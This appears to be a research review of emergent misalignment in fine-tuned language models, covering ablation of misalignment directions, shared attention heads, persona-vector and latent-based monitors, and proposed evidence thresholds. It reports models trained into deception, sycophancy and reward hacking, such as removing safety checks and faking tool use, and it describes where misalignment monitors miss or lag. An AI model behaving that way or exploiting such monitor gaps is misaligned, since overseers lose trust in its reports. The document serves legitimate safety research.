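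Full fine-tuning on insecure code isn't safe in general. Li and colleagues used it on four models, including Qwen3.5 27B, Gemma 3 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B. On 2,000 prompts from real users, the models' answers averaged 27.7 out of 100 on the judge's evil score, which is far from zero, though it isn't a misalignment rate. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning may be specific to Qwen2.5, but it still means that an ablation result from a LoRA model may not hold for full fine-tuning on the same data.

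### Shared attention heads

Models might also share the components that produce a direction. Haseeb and Tahir looked for these in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with LoRA on medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 368 attention heads, they copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the parent model and measured how far this moved the parent's layer-23 activations toward the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. They ranked the heads by this effect, separately for each fine-tuned model.

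Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads, the expected number of heads in all three would be about 0.001. All the top heads came from layers 17 to 22, but if the draws were limited to those layers, the expected number would still be only about 0.01.

The replacement experiment described earlier for the medical model shows whether the heads matter for behavior. Haseeb and Tahir ran it on all three models, using each model's own top five:

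| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Reduction from replacing the top five | 41% | 75% | 73% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads, and the top five heads lowered misalignment more than any of those sets in all three models. Coherence didn't fall. The medical result is the weakest, since random heads also lowered misalignment somewhat. All the rates come from only nine prompts, but this is less of a worry for the financial and sports models, where the effect is large.

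Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads are interchangeable. They moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how much of the recipient's own effect this restored. Four of the six transfers restored an average of 98% to 119%. The other two, which both used the medical model as the source, restored less, with the lower average at 59%. These figures are based on the models' preference between fixed answers, all written by the medical model, which is a less direct measure than counting misaligned answers.

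These results considerably strengthen the case for a shared mechanism across advice datasets, because they involve specific components as well as an average direction. All three models have the same parent, so the heads probably had similar roles before training. Repeating the experiment with a model trained on insecure code would show whether it uses the same heads to write a different direction or uses different heads.

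### Model families

Researchers can't use cosine similarity to compare directions across model families. Llama and Qwen have different internal coordinates, and often different numbers of them, so a direction in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Researchers have to learn a mapping between the models' coordinates or compare the results of separate experiments.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a crosscoder trained on both Llama and Qwen to convert persona vectors from Llama's activation space into Qwen's. The converted vectors, including one for sycophancy, could steer Qwen. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining could steer the finished instruction-tuned model without conversion. Both results suggest that persona directions are fairly general features of language models. Neither study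 involved a model with emergent misalignment, so it remains unknown whether harmful fine-tuning uses those directions in every model family.

A more basic problem is that the misalignment often doesn't appear. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and evaluated more than a million answers. They reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, and the misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar result in Gemma 2 27B. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control but gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the control.

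A removal share can't be measured in a model that stays aligned, so published shares come from combinations of model and data where the effect is strong, and they might not be typical of weaker cases. All of them come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o steered against selected latents at a tuned strength, which doesn't give a removal share. No developer appears to have published one for a frontier model in 2026.

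### Response length

Superficial differences between datasets can also look like differences in alignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice then failed to misalign it, as if it had become immune.

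The safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, so the apparent lasting change in its values was largely a side effect of answer length.

They also looked for the sudden turn in the LoRA weights that earlier work had reported when misalignment appears. They found one turn, at around step 200 of the first round, and none in the later rounds. It didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, so a sharp turn in the weights is not a reliable sign that a model is becoming misaligned.

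Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggested. Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in Rao and colleagues' own safe answers, not in the datasets other groups had used. This seems right, and it would mean that the finding undermines the apparent immunity but not the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Drake and Eberstadt also found no sign that length explains their comparison between training methods. Coherent prose answers averaged about 111 words after LoRA on insecure code, 95 after full fine-tuning on insecure code and 126 after full fine-tuning on secure code.

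Answer length could still distort a direction, even after averaging within each answer. If misaligned answers are usually shorter than aligned ones, a difference of means will include whatever the model represents about length. The directions from two advice models could then have a high cosine similarity partly because both models give short answers when misaligned. Researchers can avoid this by computing each direction from pairs of misaligned and aligned answers with similar lengths.

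### A minimal replication

A replication that could settle most of these disagreements would need about three model families, four datasets and five seeds, or 60 harmful fine-tunes.

Testing three model families would help because deleting a code direction from a medical model gives different results in Qwen and Olmo. A third family, such as Llama, would suggest which result is unusual. A short pilot should first confirm that each parent model becomes misaligned.

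The datasets could be bad medical advice, risky financial advice, insecure code, and the same bad medical advice rewritten as code. Comparing the two medical datasets would help separate the effect of format from that of content. Each dataset also needs a harmless control with the same format and similar answer lengths.

Five seeds per combination is a compromise. If one run in five fails to produce misalignment, as in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the chance of seeing no failed runs is 51% with three seeds, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Researchers should set in advance the minimum misalignment a run must show for them to compute a direction from it, and report the runs that fall short.

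They would then test each model under seven conditions:

- no ablation
- its own direction
- a direction from another seed with the same data
- one direction from each of the other three datasets
- a control direction unrelated to misalignment that accounts for a similar share of the activations

The third condition matters because a direction from another seed may remove much less misaligned behavior than the model's own direction. If it does, a poor result with another dataset's direction is little evidence that the dataset made the difference. The comparison should use one set of questions to find all the directions and another to measure all the rates of misaligned behavior, with the same layers and judge throughout.

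The number of answers needed per condition depends on the dataset. For a model that is misaligned 20% of the time, 800 answers are enough to detect a halving. Models trained on insecure code are misaligned 3.4% of the time, so a halving would be a drop of 1.7 percentage points. With 800 answers, the margin of error on that drop would be about 1.5 points, so these models need about 4,000. Over all 60 models and seven conditions, the total is about 670,000 answers, fewer than Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated.

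Training with LoRA would keep the compute manageable. Researchers could also repeat the medical and insecure-code runs with full fine-tuning in one model family, preferably not Qwen2.5, because training on insecure code produces too little misalignment in those models to ablate.

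## Predicting misalignment, and competing explanations

With dozens of models, measuring how far fine-tuning has shifted each one along a direction takes much less work than ablating the direction. Several groups have found that this shift predicts which models are misaligned, but a direction can predict misalignment perfectly without causing any of it.

Suppose harmful fine-tuning always shifts activations by 10 units along each of two directions, A and B, while harmless fine-tuning shifts them along neither. Only the shift along A affects later layers. The shift along B then perfectly predicts which models are misaligned, but ablating B removes no misalignment. Because the two shifts are always equal, measuring them in more models can't show which direction causes the misalignment, so an intervention is needed.

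In real models, the direction that best predicts a behavior isn't always the one that best controls it, at least for behaviors other than misalignment. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 for control, compared with 0.530 for another direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the best directions for detecting and controlling a behavior, which was close to 0° for output format but about 83° for hallucination. At 83°, deleting the detecting direction would leave more than 98% of the component along the controlling one.

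### Early warning from the toxic persona latent

Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent causes misalignment, and the latent's activity also predicts which models are misaligned. Wang and colleagues measured how much this activity had risen in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on good and bad data, and the increase separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. The latent's activity on a single test prompt was enough to classify a model accurately.

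This success is partly due to how they found the latent, which they picked from those that rose most in nine of the misaligned models. But they ranked the latents by comparison with the original GPT-4o, so this one could also have risen in models trained on correct answers. The fact that it stayed low in those models is more informative than its rise in the misaligned ones.

They also varied the share of bad answers in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the latent had already risen substantially at 5%. The latent therefore gives early warning of bad data, but because each mixture produced a separate model, the result doesn't show that the latent rises before misalignment within a single training run. It also took a smaller share of bad data to make models write vulnerable code than to make them broadly misaligned, so the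 latent's early rise might partly reflect the narrow task.

A latent can also stay raised after a repair, even when the model shows almost no measured misalignment. In the insecure-code model that Wang and colleagues repaired with correct health advice, the latent never quite returned to its original level. This could be a harmless trace, or a sign of misalignment that the test questions don't bring out. Testing the repaired model on prompts that resemble its original training data would help show which, as Dubiński and colleagues did with other models.

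The same question applies to the model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but misbehaved in other ways. The latent was more active in this model than in its control, though less active than in broadly misaligned models. Wang and colleagues see this higher activity as a possible early warning of other kinds of misbehavior.

However, steering GPT-4o with the latent made it remove safety checks and invent facts more often, as the cheating model did, but did not make it pretend more often to have used tools it lacked. Steering with a different latent, associated with deception, did increase that pretending. For this one behavior, the toxic persona latent looks like direction B, in that it is more active in a model that misbehaves, but there is no evidence that it causes the misbehavior.

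The latent can miss misalignment too. After 5 to 10 steps of training on some human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave a mix of misaligned and incoherent answers, and the latent was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, partly because the misalignment rate was below 1% in models that stayed coherent. They may well be right, but a developer who monitored only this latent would probably not notice the problem.

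In one experiment, they went beyond correlation by adding the latent to the original GPT-4o. This reduced the model's prediction error on every dataset of wrong advice and increased it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training reduces this error, so training on wrong advice should increase the latent's activation. This helps explain why the activation rises, but not how much of the model's misbehavior after training depends on the latent.

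### Predictions from persona vectors

Anthropic tested persona vectors as predictors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. According to a summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the shift along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the finished model showed the trait. The vectors also had predictive value before training. The researchers ran real conversations through the model and selected those that activated the sycophancy vector most. Training on these produced more sycophancy than training on random conversations, even after a language model had filtered out openly sycophantic examples.

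In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared several monitors for predicting misalignment in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They saved a checkpoint every 10 training steps and called it dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They used earlier fine-tunes on other datasets to fit each monitor, so that its measurement could be converted into a predicted misalignment rate. The last column shows the probability that a monitor ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

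| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Shift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the whole shift, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The "evil" vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The size of the whole shift, regardless of direction, ranked the checkpoints at least as well. So the vector's good ranking score is weak evidence that misalignment works through it.

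The best monitor used seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of directions matters. The shift along the main axis of the seven-trait space was not enough on its own to predict misalignment. Two Llama models had shifted about equally far along that axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Harmless training also produced large shifts. After training on safe sports advice, Llama stayed aligned but moved 72% as far as it did after training on dangerous sports advice.

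The seven-trait monitor gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it to decide when to run a full test, because it takes little compute, and note that it doesn't identify the cause of misalignment.

#### Same false fact, different misalignment

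Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that, in one case, persona vectors could not be used to tell which of two datasets was worse. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts, with two datasets for each. They generated one by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers.

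For 11 of the 12 facts, the dataset written under instructions to assert a falsehood caused more misalignment than the other false dataset. Yet the two had similar projections onto all eight persona vectors, including "evil". Both projected further onto the hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness vectors than true answers did, so the projections distinguished false data from true data but did not predict how much misalignment the false data would cause.

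How strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the *true* fact was a much better predictor of misalignment. Among models trained on the more harmful version, this measure correlated at 0.96 with misalignment on the standard questions, although one fact, about Pluto, caused more misalignment than the pattern predicted. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to state things it still represents as false.

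This explanation is partly compatible with the few-directions account, because they read the model's belief from a linear probe, which is itself a direction in the activations, though not a persona direction. They also measured the belief after training but compared the two datasets' persona projections in the original model, so the trained models may differ along the persona vectors too. Ablating those vectors in both trained models would show whether the gap in misalignment depends on them.

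### Distance from the training data

Most of these predictors try to tell which *models* are misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues predict which *prompts* will get harmful answers, before any harmful training. They run a prompt $x$ through the parent model, take the activation $h_P(x)$ at its last token, and compute its distance from the average activation $\mu$ of the training prompts:

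$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\!\left(h_P(x),\, \mu\right).$$

They did this for 822 prompts from real users and sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20. They then compared each group's distance with the average "evil" score of the fine-tuned model's answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was only −0.07.

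The figure of −0.73 would be weaker for individual prompts, because averaging over 20 of them removes much of the noise. It also comes from the best layer for each model, though the pattern appeared at many layers. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, the open-endedness of prompts could also explain the pattern, since open-ended prompts tend to lie closer to these data and leave a model more room to say something harmful. Li and colleagues found no such strong link between open-endedness and distance for insecure code, where distance still predicted harmfulness.

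The few-directions account doesn't predict which prompts are most affected, unless researchers add an assumption about the prompts on which fine-tuning activates the direction. Both accounts could be true, since fine-tuning might shift activations along the misalignment direction most on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from that data would then predict how large the shift is, and the shift would cause the bad answers.

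Researchers could test this by measuring the shift along the direction on each prompt and then ablating the direction. If the combined account is right, the shift should be larger on nearby prompts, and ablation should reduce misaligned answers to the same rate on nearby and distant prompts. If nearby prompts still got worse answers than distant ones after ablation, something other than the direction would be causing the pattern.

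#### Reworded prompts

Neither distance nor the misalignment direction predicts the effect of small wording changes well. Li and colleagues either paraphrased the eight standard questions or added random tokens at the end, then tested how well three measures predicted the change in the "evil" score. The table shows the rank correlations. Good prediction would mean a strongly negative correlation for distance and a strongly positive one for each of the two directions.

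| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
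| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Li and colleagues present this as a failure of the misalignment direction, but distance did worse than that direction in five of the six cases. The fitted direction did best throughout, which is not surprising because they had fitted it to harmfulness scores on the 822 user prompts, whereas a difference of means is not fitted to such scores. The fitted direction is also a single direction, so its success doesn't count against a low-dimensional account. A direction that predicts small changes badly could still carry much of the misalignment, and B could carry none of it even if it predicted perfectly.

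#### Models told to be evil

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning four models on insecure code affected them differently from telling them to be evil. This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment is a general switch to an evil persona, which predicts similar behavior in both cases. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with an evil system prompt, and +0.43 with eight examples of evil answers instead of the system prompt.

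The average for the evil prompt hides large differences between models. In Olmo, the prompt produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning (−0.66 against −0.65), but in Gemma the correlation was positive (+0.69). The prompt also made answers much more harmful (an average score of 50, compared with 28), which might obscure differences between prompts.

These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model adopt the same villainous persona in every context. They fit well with a persona that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data, as does the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found when prompts contained coding cues. The few-directions account requires only that bad answers depend on the same direction wherever they occur. Li and colleagues' better evidence against a common direction is that ablating the insecure-code direction made a medical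 model worse.

### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. They had four large models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. Each character rated each of 30 statements about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

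After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. But it also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so more than half of the increase occurred without harmful data. Consistency, which measures how closely a character's repeated answers agree, fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. The drop was larger with insecure code in all four models, so the harmful data seem to contribute, but ordinary fine-tuning explains most of the drop.

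General loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. None of the models had a detectable drop on MMLU, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple task that required the same kind of one-number answer. However, the characters' average ratings moved further apart, by 70% on average. This fits the hypothesis less well, because it is not what one would first expect from a model that can no longer tell characters apart. Costa and Vicente interpret it as a loss of nuance, with characters now agreeing or disagreeing completely, which is plausible.

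They also examined activations in Qwen3-235B for 1,000 characters. To estimate how many directions the differences between characters occupy, they used the participation ratio

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $n$ if it is spread equally over $n$. Adding the same vector to every character's activation leaves it unchanged, so the simplest few-directions account predicts no change.

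At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. That drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two drops differed by only half a point. With one training run per dataset, a difference that small could easily come from the random seed, and even the last-layer result needs repeating.

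Costa and Vicente also argue that most of the models trained on insecure code didn't resemble any of eight toxic characters. Without role-play, most of these models rated nearly everything highly, including care and fairness, whereas the original models gave care and fairness low ratings when playing any of the characters. However, a deceptive villain would also claim to value fairness, and none of the eight descriptions called for hiding one's values.

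Costa and Vicente acknowledge that collapse and a shift toward a darker persona can occur together. Only collapse, however, predicts changes in characters unrelated to misalignment, such as the tour guide. Ablating the misalignment direction and repeating the questionnaire would help to separate the two. If the misaligned answers disappeared but the tour guide's ratings stayed extreme and erratic, the direction would account for the misalignment but not the collapse.

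They suggest a test that tries to prevent the collapse by adding a loss term to the harmful training. The term would keep role-played answers close to the original model's. If the model still became misaligned while its characters stayed intact, collapse would not be necessary for misalignment. If the model stayed aligned, the result would be harder to interpret, because the extra term might have kept it from learning the harmful data.

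## What share must be explained before the claim is established

Whether a removal share of 36%, 54% or 99% is enough depends on the claim it supports. "This direction is a cause of the model's misalignment" requires a much smaller share than "a few features mediate emergent misalignment", and papers don't always distinguish between the two. The abstract by Drake and Eberstadt describes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B as "mediated" by a persona direction. Two sentences later, it reports that ablating a model's own direction roughly halves the misalignment. Both statements can be true, since mediation can be partial, but a reader of only the first would probably expect a larger share.

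### The argument by premises

The full argument from a few directions to misalignment in general has five premises:

1. Adding the directions to the parent model produces the misalignment.
2. Removing them from the fine-tuned model removes at least a set share of it.
3. The remainder is not the work of another organized mechanism.
4. The same results hold across seeds, datasets, training methods and parent models.
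5. The behaviors tested represent misalignment at large.

Weaker claims need only some of these.

| Claim | Adding produces it | Share removed | Remainder | Holds across models | Behaviors are representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction is a cause of this model's misalignment | Not needed | Above zero | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| It is the main cause | Not needed | More than half | No rival of similar size | Not needed | Not needed |
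| A few features mediate emergent misalignment | Needed | Nearly all | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Misalignment in general runs through personas | Needed | Nearly all | Needed | Needed | Needed |

A direction is a cause of misalignment if deleting it reliably lowers the misalignment rate and deleting a comparable control direction does not. It can be a cause even if adding it to the parent model does nothing, because the misbehavior may also require some other change that fine-tuning made.

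To establish that one route is the main cause of misbehavior, researchers have to delete the other plausible candidates too and compare the results. A removal share of 100% isn't enough, because when misbehavior requires two routes at once, deleting either one eliminates it, and they can't both be the main cause.

The claim about personas also requires that the directions represent characters, which no removal share can establish. Nadaf tested part of this by requiring in advance that the shared persona subspace overlap by less than 0.30 with similar subspaces for writing style and topic. The overlaps were 0.18 for style and 0.10 for topic. This rules out the simplest alternatives, but the subspace could be distinct from both and still not represent a character.

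#### Adding a direction can work too well

Researchers who trace circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, use two similar tests. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures "faithfulness", the performance that remains when researchers disable everything outside the circuit, and "kill", the effect of disabling the circuit. High faithfulness doesn't show that the intact model depends on the circuit, because other components might do the same job when the circuit is missing.

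Faithfulness also has two common summary measures. One gives a circuit a higher score the better it performs, even when it outperforms the whole model. The other penalizes any difference from the whole model's performance, in either direction. Steering studies implicitly use the first measure when they present a very high induction ratio as a strong result. By the second measure, Nadaf's ratio of 164% at the strongest coherent dose matches fine-tuning less closely than the 71% at the dose below it. The second measure suits the first premise better, because the question is whether the directions reproduce what fine-tuning did.

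### Candidate thresholds

#### More than half

One argument for a 50% threshold is that, in ordinary language, a direction that accounts for less than half of the misalignment is hard to call the main cause. Current experiments could also plausibly test this threshold.

Drake and Eberstadt's ablation in the most effective band of layers comes close to meeting the 50% threshold. Subtracting the control fine-tune gives a removal share of 57%. If the 800 answers in each condition are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 69%. Pooling the answers with those from their rerun narrows the interval, but it still includes 50%. The best estimate is above half, but the data don't establish that the true share is.

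#### 90%

Some circuit studies set the threshold at 90%. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) examines how three models that process images and text judge whether one object is, say, left of another. It ranks the attention heads by influence and looks for the smallest set whose ablation removes at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In Ministral 3, one of the three models, that set contained 7 of the 832 heads.

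In the reverse test, Stöhr and colleagues kept only the top-ranked heads and ablated all the others. The model recovered more than half of its original preference only when they kept 71 to 100% of the heads. They conclude that the computation is spread across the model, although it can't work without a few top-ranked heads. Removing 90% of a behavior by ablating a few components can therefore establish that those components are necessary, but it falls far short of establishing that little else is involved.

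They used a 90% cut-off to choose which heads to steer, and other cut-offs worked less well. That supports using 90% to choose heads, but it doesn't justify using the same figure for misalignment. They also measured a continuous preference between answers, which avoids the cut-off problem that affects misalignment rates.

Small changes in a threshold can reverse a conclusion. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares an ordinarily trained version of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, with one trained to withstand small disturbances to its inputs. It counts how many connections each version needs to keep a given share of its performance on the simple task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

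| Share of performance kept | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary version looks simpler than the robust one at a 70% threshold, but it needs eight times as many connections at 95%. Elimadi therefore reports results at all five thresholds, and treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit. Whether "a few" directions account for misalignment could also depend on the threshold. Three directions might be enough to explain 80% of a model's misalignment, while explaining 95% might take thirty, so researchers should report the number needed at several thresholds.

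Passing a threshold also doesn't show that researchers have found the only explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as adequate if pruning the rest of the network lowers performance by no more than a small tolerance. It calls a task's circuits "non-unique" if two different circuits both pass, and strongly so if they barely overlap. Two different small sets of directions could likewise each pass a test of whether they explain misaligned behavior.

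#### No meaningful difference from the control fine-tune

A stricter threshold requires the ablated model to misbehave no more often than a control model that never saw the harmful data, because the control's rate is what the misalignment rate would be if that data had no effect.

Finding no statistically significant difference between the ablated model and the control doesn't establish the claim. Suppose 3 of 100 answers from the ablated model are misaligned, and 1 of 100 from the control. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points, so the ablated model could still be substantially more misaligned than the control. If a nonsignificant result were enough, a small study would be more likely to support the claim than a large one, because it is less likely to detect a remaining difference.

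Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest leftover they are willing to treat as negligible. They then assume that the leftover is at least that large and reject this only if the data rule it out. At the usual 5% level, the condition is

$$(\hat m_A - \hat m_C) + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta,$$

where $\hat m_A$ and $\hat m_C$ are the measured rates for the ablated model and the control, and SE is the standard error of their difference. A full equivalence test also requires the difference to be above $-\delta$. For leftover misalignment, the upper limit matters more, although an ablated model that scores much better than its control may have started refusing too often.

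A smaller margin requires more answers. If both models truly give misaligned answers 1% of the time, researchers need about 1,200 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of passing the test with a margin of one percentage point. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, they need about 120,000 from each.

Among the published ablations, only Soligo and colleagues' result is clearly near this threshold. Their ablated model gave misaligned answers 0.25% of the time, which is less than a point above any possible control, since no control can score below zero. Whether it formally meets the threshold depends on the number of questions and answers. Drake and Eberstadt's rate of 9.8%, compared with 1.0% for the control, fails under any reasonable choice of margin.

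Nadaf set an equivalence range in advance for a different experiment, which tested whether an edit could remove broad misalignment while sparing the model's ability to portray a bad author. The edit showed no detectable selectivity, but Nadaf reports this only as a failure to find a difference. With prompts as the unit of analysis, the interval extended beyond the equivalence range. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was also larger than the range, so the experiment had little chance of showing equivalence.

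#### A bar fixed in advance

Researchers can also choose their own threshold if they do so before seeing the results. Nadaf did this several times. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf required a published misaligned model to score at least 15% under the study's judge, because a strong reduction would otherwise have been impossible to measure. The model later scored 27.9%. The persona subspace also passed its tests against style and topic.

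Other results missed their thresholds. One experiment tested whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects shifts the model toward misaligned answers more than the separate effects would predict. It does, but the extra shift was 12.6, and Nadaf had required 44.1 on the same scale. The most informative failure came from deleting the subspace during training. Misalignment fell to zero, but the model also lost the narrow task that Nadaf had required it to keep. Without that requirement, the result would have looked like a complete success and passed every other threshold considered here.

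Setting a threshold in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that their result happens to pass, but the threshold can still be too low. If Nadaf had announced that deleting the subspace from the finished model must remove at least 30% of the misalignment, the 36% result would have passed with nearly two-thirds of the misalignment remaining.

#### No agreed standard

No one appears to have proposed a minimum share for claims about emergent misalignment. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest thing to a standard. It argues that research on humanlike failures such as deception and sycophancy often claims more than its evidence supports, and it distinguishes behavioral evidence (what a model does), functional evidence (what harm this causes in realistic use) and causal-mechanistic evidence (why the model does it). A claim that directions mediate misalignment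 needs causal-mechanistic evidence, which requires interventions, tests of alternative explanations, and a check that the model keeps its general abilities.

They set no numerical threshold and reject a universal one. Their experiments also suggest why a single number would be hard to apply. When they scored the same answers with different judges and rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Such differences can cancel out in a removal share, but an absolute margin of one point is about 27% of the lowest rate and 8% of the highest.

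The choice of control isn't settled either. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 5.9% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. They treat this as a baseline for what harmless but unusual data can do, while other researchers use the same kind of data as an example of emergent misalignment. An ablated model with a rate of 5% would be about as misaligned as a control trained on odd tastes, but more misaligned than one trained on good medical advice. The good-advice control is better for measuring what harmful content adds because it keeps the subject and format the same.

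### The threshold depends on the use

A removal share that satisfies a scientist could be far too low for a developer who wants to repair a model. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time and its control almost never does.

| Share removed | Misaligned answers left per million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100,000 |
| 90% | 20,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 |
| 99.99% | 20 |

For a repair, the rate of misaligned answers that remains on realistic prompts matters more than the share removed. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, removing 90% of them would be an impressive result about the mechanism, but it would leave 20,000 per million, and few companies would release a chatbot with that rate. The 20% comes from questions that researchers selected because they bring out misalignment. On the broader set of 48 questions, GPT-4o's rate was 5.9%, and removing 90% of that would still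 leave 5,900 per million.

For monitoring, a developer needs a signal that rises whenever a model becomes misaligned and seldom rises otherwise. The signal doesn't have to cause the misalignment, so it matters little how much misaligned behavior disappears when the directions are removed.

Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think behavioral evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or further investigation. They require causal-mechanistic evidence mainly for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) that have to hold in unfamiliar conditions. They add that the threshold should depend on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed problems.

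The kind of misbehavior that remains after ablation can matter more than the amount. If ablation eliminates rants about enslaving humanity but leaves a few well-disguised lies, the removal share could be 95% while most of the danger remains. The third premise is therefore separate from the second. A small remainder of scattered judge errors is compatible with the claim that a few features mediate emergent misalignment, but an equally small remainder of one consistent behavior suggests another mechanism.

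### Which behaviors the share covers

Emergent misalignment attracted attention because it is vivid, and the standard questions used to test for it invite cartoonishly villainous answers. If any form of misalignment depends on a representation of a bad character, this one probably does. Eliminating a large share of it by removing a few directions would therefore be little evidence that the same method works on less dramatic forms.

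Domingues and colleagues measured how well the misalignment rate on the eight standard questions predicts other behaviors. Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, that rate tracked the average change across eight kinds of misbehavior well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It was much less informative about which kinds had changed, leaving 40.5% of that variation unexplained. A longer list of 56 questions still left 35.8% unexplained.

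The rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions explained 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment, 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Deception increased more than any other behavior in nine of the 13 datasets. The fit for deception may be poor partly because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase. Still, a direction that eliminated every misaligned answer to the standard questions would be much better evidence about anti-human sentiment than about deception.

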